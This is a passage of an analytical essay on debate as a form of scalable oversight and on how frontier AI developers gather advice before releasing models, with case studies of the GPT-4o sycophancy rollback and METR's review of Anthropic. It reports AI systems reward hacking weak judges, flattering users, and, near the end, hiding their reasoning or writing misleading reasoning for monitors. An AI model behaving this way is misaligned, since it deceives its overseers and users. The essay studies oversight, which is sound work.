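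*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser and both people and language models as judges.

| Advisers and judges | No advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human advisers, human judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 advisers, human judges | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
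| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo advisers, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo advisers, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The exception in the second row arose partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

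In about half of the mistaken human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply it. Judges learned more from debaters than from consultants, even though debaters quoted a little less per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't.

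A second adviser may matter more as advisers become more skilled. When Khan and colleagues gave each adviser the most persuasive of several arguments, model judges became less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate.

### What the judge can't read

The judges in these experiments couldn't see a text that the advisers could quote. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps without a hidden text. They used language models as advisers and judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. But debate clearly beat unaided judging only when the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then the weakest judge gained nothing. On text questions without a hidden article, one judge model did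 slightly better with debate than alone, another showed no clear difference, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse.

When the judge can't see the text that contains the answer, the debaters read it for her. Each can leave out the passages that hurt his side, but his opponent will look for them. If she can already see everything, the debaters can only help her reason about it, and she has to be able to tell good reasoning from bad. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, judges who could read the article themselves did best. A leader with time to read the safety team's test results should therefore read them rather than rely on a debate about them.

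The usual comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which few companies would ask of a consultant they hired. Kenton and colleagues also looked at consultants who argued for the answer they believed. These consultants were right on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge who always believed them would have been right just as often. On those questions, judges did better with such a consultant than with a debate. An opponent helped judges catch the consultant's mistakes but also made them reject some of his correct answers. For a leader, a second adviser is therefore most valuable if the first is often wrong, or if following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

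### Results since 2025

More recent experiments have tested judges who already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. The AI advisers could cite reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners, and made sure about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The debaters had no hidden text to quote.

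| Human judges' accuracy, before and after | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, consultants who argued for a false answer persuaded about half of the judges who had started out right to change their minds. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views, but only 5 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance.

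Carro and colleagues' judges improved significantly after a debate, but they were still not much more accurate than if they had guessed. They had also started ten points below the consultancy group. The two groups finished nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other. The judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy less well than in Khan and colleagues' debates, where debaters could quote a hidden story. Among judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence, 74 percent were right in Carro and colleagues' experiment, compared with 94 percent in Khan and colleagues' debates.

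Language models benefited less consistently from debate as judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop just short of statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which debate helps a model judge that can already see the whole problem. One model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solution. A critic then commented on the solution and could agree or disagree. The critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairings of advisers and judges. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. For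 example, a critic might give an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

If the judge is much less capable than the advisers, it may be better for them to settle what they can first, so that she has to choose between them only when they still disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, this makes a weak judge more accurate than debate does, as long as the advisers can estimate reasonably well how likely they are to be right. But the heads of product and safety might settle on a compromise that suits them both, and the leader would then learn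 less than she would have from an open argument.

### Learning to persuade the judge

Advisers who work with the same leader for years can learn what convinces her. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to answer mathematics questions and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In another version, they also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 75 percent with the critic, compared with 73 percent without it, and held up as training continued instead of falling.

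The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left out some useful detail. Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rewriting one side's speeches with tricks such as jargon or padding moved human judges towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

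### What arguments and quotes add to bare reports

When two debaters defend different answers, each wants the judge to choose their side, whatever the truth is. If they could only make unsupported claims, this would be the same zero-sum game as the yes-or-no release, and the judge would be right half the time. Judges who were right 84 or 88 percent of the time must therefore have learned from something that cheap-talk models leave out.

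Khan and colleagues' results suggest that it was mostly the quotes that helped the judges. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument let the dishonest debater explain away the evidence. Without verified quotes, he could also invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

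Debate with quotes thus resembles the theory of checkable claims, in which one of two opposed advisers always wants to reveal what the other hides. Real debaters are less thorough than that theory assumes. In 46 percent of the human debates that ended in the wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence well. In a quarter of the debates that ended in the wrong verdict, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

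An argument can help even without quotes if the judge can check it herself, as when one side in a programming problem gives an input that makes the program fail. If she can't check it, the argument is little more than cheap talk, though a lie may still be harder to defend at length than to state as a single number.

### Questions about risk

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which everyone who had read the story without a time limit agreed. A leader considering a release has to ask how likely serious misuse is and how much risk the benefits would justify. No document contains the answer to the first question, and the second is partly a matter of values. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political, ethical or ideologically charged issues.

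The judges also knew that exactly one of two answers was right. When a leader is deciding whether to release a model, both teams may be wrong, or the best decision may lie somewhere between their proposals. Michael and colleagues' judges found out the correct answer after every debate, so they could learn from their mistakes. A leader who holds back a model never finds out what harm it would have done, and a harmless release doesn't prove that the risk was small.

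Some parts of a release decision are closer to the experiments. When the two teams argue about whether a safeguard stopped a particular attack, or how many hours testers spent trying to get past it, the leader could check their claims against the test logs. The teams may agree on every log entry and still disagree about the likelihood of an attack that nobody has tried yet.

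## How frontier AI developers arrange advice before a release

Whether the head of an AI company hears such an argument depends on how her company brings her advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for handling the most severe risks from their models. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* was still "the foundation" of its approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April.

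The frameworks show only which advice each company has promised to give its decision-makers. In practice, a company may follow its rules loosely, or its leader may hear better arguments in undocumented meetings.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership gets its formal advice from the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different functions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards against misuse. It judges how much risk remains and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

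The leader therefore hears from a group that has already discussed the matter. If its members settle on a compromise and do not report their disagreements, she may never learn how strong the case was on either side. OpenAI describes the group as sending recommendations to leadership and does not mention minority opinions.

The two reports cover different subjects rather than opposing sides of the decision. Both are about risk, and neither presents the product team's case for a release.

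The group also recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs, which gives leadership more than two options. In theory, this makes opposed advisers much more useful than they would be for a yes-or-no choice. Leadership loses that advantage if the discussion covers only whether the model is safe enough.

OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks of severe harm. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that do this during development too. This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the release, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is small enough, which is what a product team and a safety team are most likely to disagree about.

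### Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

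This is a fairly strong rule for putting dissent in writing. The experts may use the comments to improve their report, but the comments still go to the chief executive separately. At least one such critique exists. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, its evidence included a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's responses to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

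The order resembles Krishna and Morgan's single round, with the experts speaking first and their critics second. The policy doesn't require the experts to answer the critics in writing, so the leader may not get a rebuttal. It also doesn't require the critics to have the opposite bias. If all the critics share the experts' outlook, they may catch errors in method but are less likely to question the conclusion.

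Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together, and the officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic doesn't state what happens if the two disagree. Read literally, the policy could mean that nothing goes ahead unless both agree, but it could also mean that the chief executive prevails. The difference affects what the chief executive learns as well as who has power, because advisers choose what to say partly by what they expect to happen if they disagree.

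If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A leader under commercial pressure might find that argument especially convenient, so the extra review makes sense.

Staff outside the formal review can raise objections too. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and the rest of the regular staff receive one with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give all regular staff the complete version. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the evidence was highly sensitive. The change protects secrets, but fewer people can now notice if something is missing from the report.

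Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on the reports, whether or not investigations confirmed them. This channel covers only breaches, so an employee who thinks the company followed every rule but reached the wrong decision has to use another route.

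The policy distinguishes internal from public deployment and allows exemptions from some filters for trusted users, but it doesn't list options for staged releases. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer. It has since paused, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Risk Reports also follow their own schedule rather than the release schedule. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. But the policy sets out the process of expert draft, written feedback and joint approval only for Risk Reports. So a leader deciding whether to release a particular model may have to rely on a critique written months earlier about its predecessor.

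Outsiders have limited ways to check how well these arrangements work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds that the reports and the company's published safety goals still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic promises to commission an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. That check could show that the feedback reached the chief executive, but not that the feedback was good or that the chief executive read it.

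### Google DeepMind

According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), a group at Google DeepMind called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, while other reviews cover the applications Google builds on its models. A separate AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Because people in a forum can answer one another, it might be closer to Krishna and Morgan's debate with a rebuttal than separate memos would be. But if the most senior person speaks first, everyone else might simply agree. Google's description of the forum includes no speaking order, no requirement to record dissent and no default decision if members are split. Google reviews models and applications separately, which in principle creates stages, because it could approve a model and still hold back a risky application of it.

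Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework added a governance section, which an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls "thin". The analysis finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page says that Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google to judge when their advice is appropriate.

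### The product team's case

None of these procedures sets up the hearing that the theory describes, in which a product team and a safety team each put a case to the leader. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention a product team. A Risk Report must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but nobody has the job of arguing for the benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

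Heads of product presumably talk to their chief executives all the time without needing a policy. If so, chief executives get a written risk assessment that other people have criticised, but they can hear the commercial case without anyone having had to criticise it. If a head of product overstates customer demand in a private conversation, no opponent is there to challenge the claim. A company could reduce this imbalance by sending the commercial case to the same reviewers as the risk assessment.

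### Outside assessors

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each added another kind of adviser. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research describes its assignment in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

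| Assessor | Staff and time | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | AI risks, with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception |

OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. The scope matters to a leader because an assessor's silence on a subject isn't reassuring if the assessor wasn't allowed to look into it.

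These advisers also differ from the theory's second adviser in their interests. Anthropic's policy asks for reviewers with no financial stake in the company and good reasons to be candid, rather than reviewers who are biased against a release. It rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. A company that can find a knowledgeable, unbiased reviewer has much less need for two advisers with opposing biases. But assessors have a reason to be gentle if they want to be invited back, and a reason to exaggerate problems if their reputation rests on finding them.

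Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI and may therefore favour wider releases itself. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Both companies keep some control over what the assessors publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the redactions cover certain sensitive findings. Anthropic had broader rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could redact any non-public information, and it removed most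 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. Readers of METR's report can therefore learn that they haven't seen important evidence. Apollo Research also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

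They still can't check the evidence themselves. When the business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not share the missing information because it might help other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off.

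Redactions withhold information from the public but not from Anthropic's chief executive, who can ask to see all of it. They may still affect the quality of the chief executive's advice, because an internal expert has more reason to be thorough if an outsider could later reveal what the expert left out. The more the company is allowed to redact, the weaker that threat becomes. The threat is credible because METR has already disagreed publicly with one of Anthropic's judgements about its own models, in the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

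Outside advice can also come too late. Under Anthropic's policy, the board receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive has approved it, and external reviewers receive it within a week of the board. Anthropic then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments could arrive about five weeks after the board got the report. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but the chief executive would already have decided. METR's staff inside the company could in principle speak up much earlier.

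A full external review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

### A case for risk

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed an arrangement closer to the theory's pair of opposed advisers. Their paper, *Safety Cases*, is mainly about how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They recommend that whoever judges this argument, called a safety case, also read a *risk case* arguing that the danger is unacceptably high. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial.

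Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates is a reason to have different people write the two cases. The people writing the risk case would need access to the same AI models and test results as the developer's own experts, or they could offer only general warnings. Nemeth's experiments suggest that they should also believe the concerns they raise.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted the proposal. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", but the experts who do so also write the company's overall assessment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models as a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, reviews that assessment in the same report. Claude may spot mistakes, but it is hardly an independent opponent when the question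 is whether models like it can be trusted.

The closest existing role is the external reviewer, whom Anthropic asks to explain any disagreement with the report's key claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further, proposing to build the whole assessment around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Apollo Research warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

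In both arrangements, the outsider responds to an argument the developer has already framed, as a devil's advocate does. A risk case would start from the opposite conclusion, as in dialectical inquiry, and could focus on a danger the developer never considered. A reviewer could still raise such a danger against Anthropic's August report, because Anthropic claims there that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

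## Release decisions on the record at AI developers

Companies rarely publish what their leaders heard before releasing a model. OpenAI did in May 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

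Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests measured sycophancy.

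Experts at OpenAI also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned that its tone and style had changed, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly mentioned sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. They launched it because the users who tried it had liked it. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that the launch was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) agreed, and thought the biggest mistake was letting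 the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the testers' vibe checks.

The testers had noticed something that the users' ratings didn't show, so this case is closest to Austen-Smith's model, in which each adviser has separate evidence. A leader in that position has to judge how much each piece of evidence is worth. This wasn't a dispute between advisers with opposing biases, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers wanted fewer launches than the leaders did, or even that they recommended holding this one back.

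The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had recently started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, and it now believes this made the model more agreeable. It then tested the model partly by asking users whether they liked it, a test that a flattering model will tend to pass.

Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic. The A/B test is favourable for 90 percent of good updates and, because people enjoy flattery, for 80 percent of sycophantic ones. Expert testers feel that something is off with 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 15 percent of good ones. A favourable A/B test lowers the leader's estimate that an update is sycophantic from 10 to only 9 percent, and the testers' unease then raises it to 28 percent. With these made-up but plausible numbers, unease among a few experts should change the leader's estimate much more than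 approval from many users.

The leaders could also have asked for better evidence than a feeling that the model was off, which can't be checked. Somebody could have put the same questions to the old and new versions and counted how often each one praised a bad idea. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy.

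OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update, but it had other options, such as a pilot. It now plans to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. If every disagreement leads to a pilot, biased advisers have a reason to disagree. Testers who don't care whether the model launches don't have that reason, so a pilot would have been a sensible response to their doubts.

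OpenAI also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests look good. That makes it more important that the testers have no stake in the decision, because a tester who wanted fewer launches could now stop one by reporting a bad feeling that nobody can check.

### Warnings that turn out to be wrong

Although the testers were right about this update, they may have been wrong about others. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, but it doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy before launches that went well. If they felt uneasy before every launch, their warning in April contained no information.

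Companies publish post-mortems about failures, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose testers object to 20 of 100 updates, and the leader launches all 100 anyway. Five of the 20 turn out badly, as do four of the other 80. A reader of the nine post-mortems will find an ignored warning in five of them and may conclude that the leader should always listen to testers. But 15 of the 20 warnings were false alarms, so blocking every update that testers objected to would have held back three good ones for every bad one.

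That might still be the right policy, since the harm from a bad update could be more than three times the benefit of a good one. To decide, she needs a record of every objection and what happened afterwards, including the objections she overruled without ill effects. A company can keep such a record, but outsiders rarely see one.

### METR's dispute with Anthropic

METR's dispute with Anthropic is closer to the models in which a second adviser can challenge the first, because METR examined much of the same evidence as the company's own experts. They disagreed about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, and the company plans stronger security, monitoring and testing once it gets there.

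Anthropic and METR had already disagreed more mildly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but that evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

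In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed research speeding up by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and argued that "about 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

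Both descriptions are true, but "less than 2" also covers 1.1. A reader who assumed the worst, as readers do in the theory of checkable claims, would have taken "less than 2" to mean "almost 2" and learned nothing new from METR's correction. But that reasoning works only if the company has no innocent reason to be vague. Anthropic has one, because it doesn't want competitors to learn how its research is going. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic left out the figure because it was bad news or because it was a trade secret, so a second adviser who has seen the figure is useful.

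METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covered. But METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models at that time was low. If METR leans towards caution, that agreement is a concession, which makes it easier to believe than a warning would be.

### What METR could check

METR depended on Anthropic for its information. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received test scores for unreleased models and data about their training, and spoke to researchers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It could therefore spot a wrong conclusion Anthropic drew from a measurement more easily than an error in the measurement itself.

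*Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力* (杨, 2026) reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but couldn't finish because Anthropic changed the scope of the assessment partway through. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR had people without such a conflict recheck the work, and a new policy requires staff in that position to step aside.

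METR had even less to work with in an October review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they gave a second opinion on its argument but no new evidence. Anthropic could also veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions, but a veto makes a favourable review less reassuring because the developer could have blocked a harsher one.

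The larger assessment found that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR's team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the tasks' difficulty.

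METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic later redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so METR seems to have given the public more new information than it gave him.

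### Anthropic's statement that it had met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the filing. Together with the other documents, they show how the company's position changed:

| Date in 2026 | Position on the speed-up |
|---|---|
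| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report: less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | First filing: Anthropic might not notice a significant speed-up until after it had happened |
| 2 November | Second version: this had already happened in the past, and Anthropic might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: the pace had roughly doubled by October |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2: this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
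| 10 November | Third version: Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. A company can meet the threshold with a single model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or with a general doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly be a major cause of the doubling, which counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. Anthropic said it had based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

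METR's criticism may have prompted the decision, but the dates don't establish this. Three days before METR published anything, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. But METR had been inside the company since August, and the two had probably discussed its findings.

Asking whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold turned out to be a poor way to learn how fast its research was going. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July. Readers could learn much more from METR's figure of 1.97 than from that shared judgement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The answer also depends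 on what counts as normal progress. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress the company made without much help from AI. METR compared it with a period that included a relatively slow stretch, which could make the increase look larger.

Anthropic made its claim harder to check by relying on expectations. An outsider can test a claimed trend against past scores, but a forecast depends on judgement, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't identify those models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them. Still, a company that waited for proof would act late, because the research behind a benchmark score is finished before the score appears.

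It isn't obvious which way Anthropic would want to mislead investors about whether it has met the threshold. Meeting it brings extra safety work and unwelcome attention, which is a reason to deny it. But investors may want to own a company whose research is speeding up, so Anthropic may also have a reason to say the threshold was met. Readers who don't know which way an adviser leans can't correct for what he leaves out. Legal penalties for misleading investors offer some protection.

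### Releases with restrictions

Anthropic's release of 9 November combined public and restricted access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and everybody can use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

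The company thus chose two combinations of access and safeguards for one model. If it could have chosen only one, a head of product worried about losing biomedical customers and a head of safety worried about biological weapons would have had to argue over a single setting for everyone. With two, the leader can ask them narrower questions, such as which laboratories need the fuller version and how to verify their identities, and can check some of the answers.

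杨 reports that during training Anthropic also limited some of the model's skills that could directly speed up AI development, including improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic kept these skills at roughly the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5, and stated that related skills such as coding did not suffer. Another model, which the August report calls Model 2, is for internal use only, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it.

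Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, but The Next Web reports that chats with contractors went unfiltered until April 2026. The company disclosed this in its August report, though most journalists wrote instead about its decision to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A leader who approves a release because of its safeguards needs somebody to check that they are running. Advisers with opposing biases can't help her with this if both assume that somebody else has checked.

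Outsiders can't tell from a finished product whether the product and safety teams fought over every restriction or agreed on the plan before any leader saw it. Easy agreements make poor news stories, so the cases that become public probably make disagreement between the teams look more common than it is.

### The staff debate of November 2026

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies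 to stop training new models.

Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Better advice would help only with the second problem. The people who ran a test can tell an executive how badly a model behaved, but hearing the results again won't change the priorities of an executive who already knows them and still prefers to release the model.

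The executives seem to understand the danger of AI at least in outline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay about controlling the pace of progress. But someone can accept that AI is dangerous in general and still underestimate the danger from a particular model, so these statements don't settle whether the employees are right.

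Other staff at the companies can check much of what the employees claim by looking at the test records or repeating the tests, but Axios readers can't. Readers also heard mainly from people worried enough to talk to a reporter. Colleagues who thought the models were safe had less reason to call one, so the story doesn't show how opinion inside the companies is divided.

The tests may also be becoming less reliable. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Most of the theory assumes that at least one adviser knows the facts that the decision depends on. If a model can fool the safety team, neither adviser may know how dangerous it is, and the leader could not find out from them, however their advice was arranged.

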